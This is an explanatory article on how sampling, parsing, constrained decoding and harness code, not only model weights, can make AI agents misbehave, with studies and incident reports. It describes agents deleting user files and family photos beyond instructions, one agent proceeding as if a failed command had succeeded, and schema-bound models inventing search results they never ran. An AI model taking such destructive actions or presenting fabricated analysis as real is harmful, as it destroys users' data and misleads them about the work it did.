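# Sampling, parsing and harness logic as hidden sources of AI agent misbehaviour

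## How a model's output becomes an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, searching the web and sending email. The model only produces text, and other programs carry out the commands it writes. The *harness*, sometimes called the scaffold, is the code that builds the model's input, runs its tools, handles errors and determines when to stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Separate software, called the *serving stack*, runs the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and converts text into numerical input and back.

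A harness can contain a great deal of code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest has a core of roughly 100 lines, while Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, has about 1.1 million. Developers also change harnesses far more often than they retrain models. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a harness update can alter which tools an agent has, how it manages its context and when it stops, without any change to the model. So when an agent deletes the wrong file or disregards an instruction, the cause may be in the model's weights or in any of several programs that connect the model to the computer.

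### One round of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the documents in a folder named `reports` by year, delete the leftover subfolder `tmp_export`, and touch nothing else. The agent works in a loop. The harness sends text to the model, and the model's reply contains a request, such as to list the files. The harness carries out the request, appends the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, where it ends once the model writes a message to the user and requests nothing further. This job might take a dozen rounds, including the one examined next, in which the agent deletes `tmp_export`.

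The harness starts with a list of messages. In Codex, the list holds general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory, the user's request and everything that has happened since. The *chat template* turns that list into one text, with special markers to show where each message begins and ends. A tokenizer then cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, a model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the template omits the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. In the tidying job, that could add a request in the user's name that the user never made.

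The model now computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i \propto \exp(z_i / T)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting outside the weights. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the leading token, while raising it spreads probability to less likely ones. Even before the temperature is applied, the logits can shift slightly from one run to the next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces this partly to the way servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of a batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, which is enough to swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

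A *sampler* then picks one token. Under *greedy decoding*, it always takes the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random according to the probabilities, often after removing the unlikely candidates. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer candidates when one token dominates and more when the probability is spread over many tokens. Because the sampler in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, a higher temperature can let more tokens through the top-p cut. A temperature of exactly zero would require division by zero, so programs usually use greedy decoding instead (this sampler does so for any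 temperature below 0.00001).

The chosen token is added to the text, and the model scores the candidates for the next position. This repeats until the reply is complete, so one draw can change everything after it. Suppose that at the start of a command the model gives "move" a probability of 97% and "delete" 3%. With the same weights, plain sampling will begin a deletion about three times in a hundred, while greedy decoding will always choose "move".

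Some systems restrict sampling further with *constrained decoding*, which at each step blocks every token that would break a required format. This guarantees only the output's format. vLLM is a program that serves open models, and according to its manual page *Tool Calling*, a developer who forces the model to use a particular tool gets "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". Forcing a call also prevents *abstention*, the decision to call no tool, even when the model should ask the user whether anyone still needs `tmp_export`.

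### From text to command

The finished reply contains a *tool call*, a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. This one names the shell tool and gives a command to delete `/home/lee/reports/tmp_export`. Nothing on the disk has changed yet. A *tool-call parser* has to find the request in the text and extract the name and the arguments. Some model families wrap their requests in tags, some write a bare object in JSON (a common notation for structured data), and some write what looks like a line of code.

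Engineers at Red Hat, which sells software for running models, describe three failures that can occur when the parser does not match the model. The parser may miss the call altogether, pass on empty arguments because the model wrote "parameters" where the parser required "arguments", or keep the first of three calls and drop the rest. Nothing crashes in these cases, so nobody gets an error message. Red Hat gives no figures on how often they occur. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that a stray comma can also make a call fail under a strict parser, while a permissive one recovers the same call and the run continues.

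Next the harness checks whether the agent may make this call and, if so, runs it. Barbaste and colleagues found that harnesses differ widely in how much they check. Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal research harness, limits cost and the number of steps. Codex combines written rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which is an operating system barrier that limits what a command can reach. But Bolin explains that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to provide their own protection.

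A permission check can also approve a damaged command. Suppose the reply hits its length limit partway through the path, right after `/home/lee/reports`. A lenient parser closes the open quotation mark and produces a valid request to delete the whole folder. Barbaste and colleagues report that Pi, another of the eleven harnesses, guards against this by running none of the tool calls in a message that the length limit cuts off.

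If a command fails, the harness may try again, but a *retry* is risky because the first attempt may have done half the work. The harness then writes the outcome into the text for the next round. The model has no other view of the disk, so a wrong report is as bad as a wrong command. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have run into this problem on Windows. In the forum thread *Agents unable to read terminal commands output*, a reply acknowledged a known bug in which the terminal tool returned no output, error message or exit code, the number by which a program signals success or failure. Another user, in *[Windows] Agent Shell tool silently no-ops*, described a tool that returned the success code after every command if the folder's path contained a # sign, although none of the commands had run.

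An agent can destroy data when it wrongly assumes that a command succeeded. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* concerns Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which by a user's account tried to create a directory, failed, and proceeded as if the directory existed. The file moves that followed overwrote all but one of the user's files. The same damage can occur whether a model ignores an error message or never receives one.

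The text grows with each round, but every model has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that it can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex performs *compaction*, replacing the history with a shorter substitute. In many systems, the substitute is a summary. A cruder method is to drop the oldest messages first. Either method may remove the user's instruction to "touch nothing else", and the model then generates its next command without it.

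### The proposal and the executed action

A model's *proposal* is the raw text it generates in one round. The *executed action* is what the software does after interpreting that text. Hydari and Iqbal write the link between them as $A_r = \mathrm{Parse}(Y_r)$, where $Y_r$ is the model's output in round $r$ and $A_r$ is the action. If the parsing changes, the same $Y_r$ can yield a different $A_r$. The formal framework in *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is also based on this distinction.

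A command can do something very different from what the model proposed. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a user described an agent that had converted some Excel files and then tried to delete one temporary folder. Its command named that folder, but the path ended in a backslash directly before the closing quotation mark. Windows does not treat that combination as the end of the path, and according to the user, the deletion spread to the root of the drive. The system recorded about 210,000 file deletions in about 40 seconds. The agent concluded that the clean-up had failed because the temporary folder was still there.

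A Codex user reported something similar in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, and suspected that the folder's name was lost as the command passed through a chain of command interpreters. Both diagnoses come from users, and the model may still be partly at fault in the Cursor case, because the backslash that caused the deletion was in the text of the command. A model that handled Windows quoting better would have left it out, and a harness that worked out the true target before deleting anything could have blocked the command.

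In another case, the software apparently did what the model proposed. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with roughly 15 years of family photos. According to a screenshot quoted by Futurism, Claude explained that its script had run a delete command on what it took for a separate, empty folder. Here the proposal was wrong, but the harness may still have contributed to the error, because it also supplies the information on which the model bases its proposals. If a faulty tool had listed the photo folder as empty, the harness would be at least partly at fault.

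For this reason, "the model's own behaviour" should mean only the probabilities that a model's weights give to outputs when the model receives the input its designers intended, with the right chat template, complete messages and accurate tool results. Because this behaviour is a distribution, a single bad run is weak evidence about it. Changing the temperature alters what users see but not the weights. The definition is somewhat imprecise because the intended input is narrower for some models than for others. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* notes that developers reportedly train some models for use with a particular harness. In mixed cases like the Cursor deletion, assigning fault requires more than reading the final command.

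### Unsafe behaviour and incorrect behaviour

Behaviour is *unsafe* if it causes harm or breaks an instruction that protects the user. It is *incorrect* if the agent gets the task wrong without doing either, such as by putting a 2023 report into the folder for 2024. The deletion of the photos was unsafe on both counts, since the user had asked the agent to delete only temporary Office files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. The same software fault can cause either kind of behaviour. A parser that drops one call out of three usually leaves some work undone, but if the dropped call was the backup and the next one was the deletion, the user loses the files.

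Much of the evidence about samplers, parsers and harnesses concerns incorrect behaviour, because most agent benchmarks score task success, as Zhang and colleagues observe. This evidence does not by itself show that these components make agents dangerous. A parser that lowers an agent's score on a coding test may even make the agent safer for a while, because an agent whose tool calls all fail cannot delete a user's photos or do anything else with its tools.

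Every incident and test score comes from a *configuration*, an exact combination of model, sampling settings, serving stack and harness. Different parties may supply these parts. For example, a laboratory may train the weights, a hosting company run them, a software firm write the harness, and a customer choose the temperature and permissions. How much of the misbehaviour comes from each stage, and who should be held responsible for it?

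## Sampling: unstable refusals and a faulty token selector

The sampler is the first program to act on the model's probabilities. It can cause misbehaviour even when it works as designed, because random drawing will sometimes pick an unlikely token. A bug can also make it return a token that a working sampler would almost never choose. Experiments on refusals show how much ordinary random drawing can change a model's behaviour, and a 2025 fault at Anthropic is a well-documented example of a broken sampler.

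### Twenty answers to the same request

Safety tests often send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, tested whether a model would give the same answer if asked again. The study used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds each. A seed is the starting number for the random generator, so a new seed gives new draws. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help with warnings, or full compliance.

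Larsen's measure of consistency is the Safety Stability Index, the share of a request's answers that carry its most common label:

$$SSI(p) = \frac{\max_c(n_c)}{N}$$

Here $p$ is the request, $n_c$ is the number of answers with label $c$, and $N$ is the number of answers, normally 20. One request for copyrighted text drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen counts a request as unstable if its index is below 0.8.

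Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests changed label at least once in 20 answers. Some of those changes come from changing the temperature. The table also gives the share of requests that changed label among the five answers at a single temperature.

| Model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
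| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. A safety test that sends each request only once would therefore mislabel about one request in thirteen.

A less consistent model is not necessarily more harmful. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, possibly because some answers at that setting were too incoherent to help anyone. Many of the changes were between refusing and helping a little. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label under the three-way scheme. That fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when they were counted as refusals.

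Instability varied greatly by type of request. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89.3% were unstable, and those roughly 100 requests make up most of the unstable set. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Most of the instability Larsen found is of the milder sort, since a model that inconsistently refuses to reproduce song lyrics is much less worrying than one that inconsistently refuses to explain how to build a weapon.

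The judge caused some of the label changes. Larsen looked for requests to which a model had given five character-for-character identical answers at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 had 154 of these, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. If the judge was just as inconsistent on the other requests, it would have produced about 50 of the 81. The problem was much smaller for Llama, where the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 such requests.

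Within the ordinary range, temperature made little difference to the average safety of another small model, OLMo-3-7B, but an unusually high setting made it clearly worse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that on one set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% up to temperature 1.0, then rose to 8.3% at 1.3. On another set, it stayed between 5.2% and 6.4%, then rose to 14.1%. At 1.6, the output on the first set had degenerated so far that it fulfilled no requests.

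### How temperature changes the odds of a bad token

A small example shows why the average can hold steady and then deteriorate. Suppose that at some point in a job an agent has only two possible next tokens. At temperature 1, the good one has a probability of 0.99 and the bad one 0.01. Under the formula for temperature, the ratio between them becomes

$$\frac{p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}}} = \left(\frac{0.01}{0.99}\right)^{1/T}$$

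At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the ratio of 1 to 99 becomes 1 to 9,801 and the bad token's probability falls to about 0.0001. At 1.3 the exponent is about 0.77, and the probability rises to about 0.028. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.3 makes the bad token nearly 280 times as likely.

Agents make many choices in a row, and small probabilities add up. If a job contains $n$ such choices and each draw is independent of the others, the chance of at least one bad draw is $1-(1-p)^n$. For 200 choices, this gives:

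| Temperature | Bad token, per choice | At least one in 200 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 2% |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 87% |
| 1.3 | 0.028 | 99.7% |

The 87% figure assumes that the agent's choices are independent. If the agent instead misreads the user's request in 1% of jobs and then makes the bad choice at every step of those jobs, the average rate per choice is still 1%, but only 1% of jobs go wrong. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used the same kind of formula for repeated requests to a model and treats independence as a practical approximation, since conditions on the server may link one answer to the next.

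Each choice in an agent's job affects later ones because it becomes part of the text on which they depend. If a bad draw leads an agent to list the wrong folder, the agent might notice the mistake when it reads the result, or it might start sorting the wrong files, which makes further bad choices much more likely. The risk also usually varies from step to step. Once a command has begun, most of its tokens are almost certain, and the risk is concentrated in a few choices, such as the one between "move" and "delete".

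Nor does a lower temperature always help, since it favours whichever token is already ahead. If "delete" is the wrong choice but has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1, it rises to about 0.69 at temperature 0.5, and greedy decoding picks it every time. An occasional mistake becomes a permanent one. (It also becomes easier to find in testing.)

Cutting off unlikely tokens can also remove the 1% risk. With top-p set to 0.95, the sampler in the example would keep only the good token, because its probability of 0.99 already exceeds the threshold. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a similar effect in two unnamed models run as agents at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One model's success rate fell at temperatures above 0.85. The other was less sensitive, apparently because its top-p and top-k settings limited how varied its responses could be. But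 the cutoff also removes good tokens when they are unlikely. If the right move is to stop and ask the user, and the model gives that only a 3% chance, the same setting can rule it out.

### Repeated runs of agents

Larsen's models were small and only answered questions, but tests of agents in 2026 found at least as much variation between runs, including in some of the strongest models. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 110 office tasks in which the request was harmless but a careless action could hurt someone. In one, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to keep the reason off a calendar that the whole company can read. Each agent tried every task five times.

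GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 9.1%. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe on at least one attempt in 51.8% of tasks, so in about 43% of tasks it was safe on some attempts and unsafe on others, even though the model, harness and request were the same. It was unsafe on every attempt in about 48% of tasks, and unlucky sampling is a poor explanation for those failures. Gemini 3.8 Flash had mixed results in about 23% of tasks and was unsafe on every attempt in about 54%.

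These rates are higher than ordinary office work would produce, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had often failed. Their automated judge also disagreed with the majority of human reviewers on 10% of the attempts they checked, and one wrong label among five attempts can make a perfect record look imperfect. They did not vary the temperature, so their results do not show how much a different setting would have helped.

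*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, running each model three times per task. Of the 876 pairs of model and task, 30.6% included both a success and a failure. When a failed run left out a required step, the same model carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In those cases the model was able to produce the step, so the failed run alone would have understated its ability.

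Not all variation between runs is harmful. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 simulated office tasks at temperature 1.0. On a scale where 1 means that all runs match, the order in which agents used their tools scored 0.87, and the arguments they gave those tools scored 0.69. Differences in tool use predicted failure. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly in the half of cases where tool use was more consistent, and 61.2% in the other half. Differences in the arguments did not predict failure, since many were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, and the study measured task success rather than safety. Still, the results suggest that an auditor should worry less about varied wording and more about an agent that checks a folder's contents in one run and skips the check in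 the next.

There is also evidence that temperature sometimes hardly matters. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tested models on 1,000 tool-use tasks at temperature 0, then reran one model, QwQ-32B, at a higher temperature. Its score on the main rule-based measure went from 75.47% to 75.60%, and the number of runs in which it got stuck repeating itself fell from 34 to 22. An average can hide changes on individual tasks, as it did in Larsen's study, but this result is evidence against any general claim that random sampling causes most tool-use failures.

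### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Developers often set the temperature to 0 to make an agent behave the same way every time. The same input often still produces different outputs, although greedy decoding should prevent this. Larsen found that at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all five times for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store most non-whole numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

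Thinking Machines Lab found that when a model generates text, the order of the sums varies because the server splits them up differently depending on how many requests share a batch. Many engineers had attributed the variation to a graphics chip running thousands of calculations at once, which finish in an unpredictable sequence. But with exactly the same set of requests, the server gives exactly the same results. The user cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the output appears to vary at random.

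Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

But rounding swaps only nearly tied tokens. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the logits differ by about 4.6, far more than a typical rounding error, so greedy decoding would still choose the good token. A long job, however, may contain many near ties. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, because a tiny rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain.

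Repeated evaluations of the same coding agent can give different scores even at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's score in one harness ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% of the problems solved. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to different solutions. Temperature 0 could also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0, while for another model, Devstral-2, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0 made no significant difference.

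Models can be made deterministic, but they run more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of the lab's two deterministic versions. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, has since added a deterministic mode that builds on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that such methods slow down every request, including those that do not need determinism, and propose an alternative.

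Sometimes the explanation is simply that the temperature was never 0. Agno, a framework for building agents, had a bug that treated a temperature of 0 on Claude models as a blank setting. Agno's *Honor temperature 0 on Claude for deterministic output* explains that requests then ran at the default, close to 1.0, without any warning. In the two-token example, this bug would raise the chance of a bad draw over 200 choices from practically zero to 87%, while the developer's code still showed a temperature of 0.

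### Anthropic's faulty token selector

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time. One bug, in the code that selects the next token, affected some of the models Anthropic ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

The sampler must find the most probable tokens. This is slow on this hardware because the system divides each model, and therefore its list of probabilities, among dozens of chips. Anthropic used a faster operation called *approximate top-k*, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

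This is worse than an unlucky draw because, in the two-token example, losing the good token leaves only the bad one, which raises the bad token's probability from 1% to 100%. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the sampler can only choose from the candidates it receives.

The bug went unnoticed for months because an earlier workaround hid it. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was 0, and they added the workaround. They later identified what looked like the root cause, a mismatch between two number formats. The models computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. The TPU's own arithmetic uses fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven, and the compiler (which translates the code into chip instructions) converted some operations to fp32 to save time.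 As a result, different parts of the calculation could give different results for which token was most probable.

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround as no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been masking the fault in approximate top-k, which now began to affect users. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the end of the problem for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 to September 5, and added Opus 3 on September 12. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They then switched to exact top-k and accepted a small loss of speed.

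Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations all missed the problem, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", as Anthropic explained (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025). The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. Meanwhile, one of the other two bugs was sending some requests to the wrong servers, and the other was occasionally putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

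Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent absence of unit tests, which check a small piece of code separately from the rest. The criticism has force, because a test can check exactly whether a selector returned the most probable tokens, without anyone having to judge the quality of Claude's writing. But such a test would have caught this fault only if it covered the particular batch sizes and configurations that triggered it.

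Anthropic reported lower quality, not harmful actions, so this is evidence only of incorrect behaviour. The same fault could be more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot, which can correct a wrong word in its next sentence. An agent that writes the wrong folder name may delete that folder before it reads the result. The status page's list of products included Claude Code.

### Is a rare sample the model's own behaviour?

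The model gave the right token the highest probability, but the faulty selector dropped it, so the error was in the software rather than the model. Responsibility is harder to assign when a working sampler draws a harmful action that had a probability of one in a thousand.

It is reasonable to blame the model, because the probability came from its weights and other models give the same action a much lower one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to five small and medium-sized models at temperature 1.0. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 to 1.0%, so they looked about equally safe. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%. With so many samples, a judge that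 wrongly flags even one answer in 10,000 would inflate both figures. If the difference between the models is real, greedy decoding did not reveal it, and better training might reduce it.

The argument for blaming the deployer starts from the formula for token probabilities, which uses exponentials. An exponential is never exactly zero, so in principle every model gives some probability to every possible text, including the most harmful commands. If any output with a probability above zero counted as the model's behaviour, every model would be at fault for every possible harmful output. Whether a rare output ever appears depends largely on how many samples are drawn. At a million requests a day, an output with a probability of one in a million appears about once a day on average. The deployer chooses how many requests to send, at what temperature, and whether to cut off unlikely tokens. A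 harness that asks again after a refusal also adds samples.

Both arguments are partly right. The rate at which a model produces a harmful action under its developer's recommended sampling settings is a property of the model. The deployer controls how many times the model is sampled and any increase in that rate that comes from using other settings. This definition has to include the recommended settings because they differ so much between models. Bjarnason and colleagues used the developers' suggested temperatures, which were 0.2 for Devstral-2, 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview.

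In the two-token example, suppose the developer recommends a temperature of 1.0 and the deployer chooses 1.3. Over 200 choices, the expected number of bad draws rises from 2 to about 5.7. Roughly a third of these would have occurred at the recommended temperature, and the deployer's setting accounts for the rest. Deployers can't always choose the temperature. Yagubyan notes that OpenAI's o1 has no temperature parameter, so its developer is responsible for both the setting and the weights. With Agno's bug, the extra risk came from the framework. When a hosting company runs an open model with the wrong decoding settings, the extra risk comes from the company.

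A single incident will rarely show whether the sampler made an unlucky draw or wrongly dropped the more likely token. If an agent writes "delete" where "move" had a probability of 99%, the text looks the same in both cases. A record of the probabilities would not settle it either, because a 1% event happens one time in a hundred. An investigator would have to look at many similar choices. If "delete" came up in about 1% of them, the sampler was working correctly, but if it came up in 20%, something between the weights and the output was broken.

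## Output formats that rule out the right action

Constrained decoding drops tokens on purpose, unlike Anthropic's faulty selector, which sometimes dropped the most probable token by mistake. Developers use it because a program that expects a JSON object with certain fields will fail on anything else, and models don't always produce the right format when prompted. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also uses it in a component called the Enforcer to block calls to tools the developer hasn't declared. But if the right action doesn't fit the format, the agent can't take it, however high a probability the model assigns to it.

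### How the software blocks tokens

The developer writes a *schema*, which describes the fields the output must have and the type of value that goes in each. A program compiles the schema into an *automaton*, a set of states, each with a list of the tokens that may come next and the state each token leads to. For a simple JSON object, the first state might allow only an opening brace, and the next only the quotation mark that begins a field's name.

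After the model computes its logits, the software looks up which tokens the current state allows and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the blocked tokens have zero probability. The sampler rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws a token. The automaton then moves to its next state, and the process repeats.

For a single choice, the result is

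$$P(y \mid \text{allowed}) = \frac{P(y)}{P(\text{allowed set})}$$

for any allowed output $y$. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to calling no tool, 0.3 to tool A and 0.1 to tool B. If the grammar (the set of outputs that the schema permits) leaves out "no tool", the allowed set has a total probability of 0.4. Tool A rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and tool B to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A log that records the probabilities after blocking will show a fairly confident call to tool A, although the model thought it more likely than not that no tool was needed.

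The formula is exact when the whole choice is one token. Most outputs are longer, and then blocking tokens one at a time can give very different odds. Suppose a harness offers two tools, `remove_folder` and `ask_user`. The model begins with "remove" 90% of the time, but in 99% of those cases it writes `remove_duplicates`, which the harness doesn't offer. The other 10% of the time it begins with "ask" and always completes `ask_user`.

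Suppose an agent's software blocks any word that can't lead to a valid tool name. It allows both of the model's possible first words, and the sampler picks "remove" 90% of the time. The software then blocks "duplicates", which leaves "folder" as the only way to continue. The agent therefore asks to delete a folder in 90% of runs, even though the model gave that call a probability of only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

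True conditioning would discard all the invalid outputs and compare only the complete valid ones:

$$P(\text{remove folder} \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.083$$

The deletion then happens about 8% of the time instead of 90%. One way to get these odds is to let the model write whole calls freely until one is valid, but in this example that would take about nine attempts on average. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) gives the general formulas for both methods and notes that exact conditioning is impractical, so researchers have developed approximations.

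The numbers are invented, but the mistake is common. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that small models often call plausible tools that are not on the list, apparently because they fall back on names common in their training data.

### Agents that stopped calling tools

A schema can also stop an agent from using its tools at all. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes an agent that analysed enquiries from foreign buyers. It was meant to search the web for the buyer's background, look up industry standards in a database, and return its analysis as a JSON object. When the developers switched on both the tools and the JSON schema, the agent returned valid JSON but never searched for anything.

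To find out why, they gave seven models the same enquiry from a lighting importer under three conditions, with five runs of each at temperature 0.5. With only the tools switched on, every model called a tool in every run. With both the tools and the schema on, the six open-weight models (20 to 397 billion parameters) made no tool calls. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, still called its tools every time. With only the schema on, the models almost always produced valid JSON. The lowest rate was 80%, for Qwen3.6-35B running on vLLM.

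The tool-call rate fell from 100% to zero in six models, a large enough drop to be credible even with only five runs of one prompt. More than 200 further queries to Qwen3.6-35B, covering other companies and markets, also produced no tool calls. Simpler schemas did not help, and neither did instructions in the prompt or an API setting that should force a tool call. Li, Zhang and Lv also fine-tuned the model on up to 6,000 examples, without effect. They checked the raw output for calls the parser might have missed and found none.

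The models produced the required fields without the information they needed. GPT-OSS-20B tended to leave fields empty. Qwen3.5-122B made up results, and in one case described a buyer's background as "Simulated Web Search Results". Some outputs set `need_search` to true, but no search followed. The most dangerous outputs were fluent, invented analyses with no sign that anything was missing. The company's tasks included checking whether a buyer was legitimate and investigating regulatory risks, so an agent with this fault could report on both without checking either.

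Li, Zhang and Lv traced the cause through the code of SGLang, one of the two serving programs they used. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with an angle bracket, but a JSON object has to begin with a brace, so the software blocks the tag at the first token. The paper overstates this by saying that an angle bracket can never occur in valid JSON. It can appear inside quoted text, but by then the model is already writing its final answer. This is also why fine-tuning failed. However much training raises the tag's logit, the software replaces it with minus infinity.

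The trace covers only the Qwen format. Other model families mark their tool calls differently. The same explanation probably applies to them, but the paper does not establish this. It is also unclear why GPT-5.4-mini was unaffected. OpenAI's servers may use a grammar that permits either a tool call or a JSON answer, or may enforce the schema in some other way.

Li, Zhang and Lv also propose a second hypothesis, "constraint priority inversion", in which a model that has to satisfy a schema and use tools gives priority to the schema. Their results give little reason to believe it. The software made tool calls impossible, so the results cannot show whether the model would otherwise have made one. If anything, the outputs with `need_search` set to true suggest that the model still favoured a search. Li, Zhang and Lv argue that the model must be largely responsible because the same thing happened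 in both SGLang and vLLM, but both programs used the same engine, XGrammar, to enforce the schema. A better test would be to ask for the JSON in the prompt without enforcing it. If the models went back to calling their tools, priority inversion would not be needed to explain the failure.

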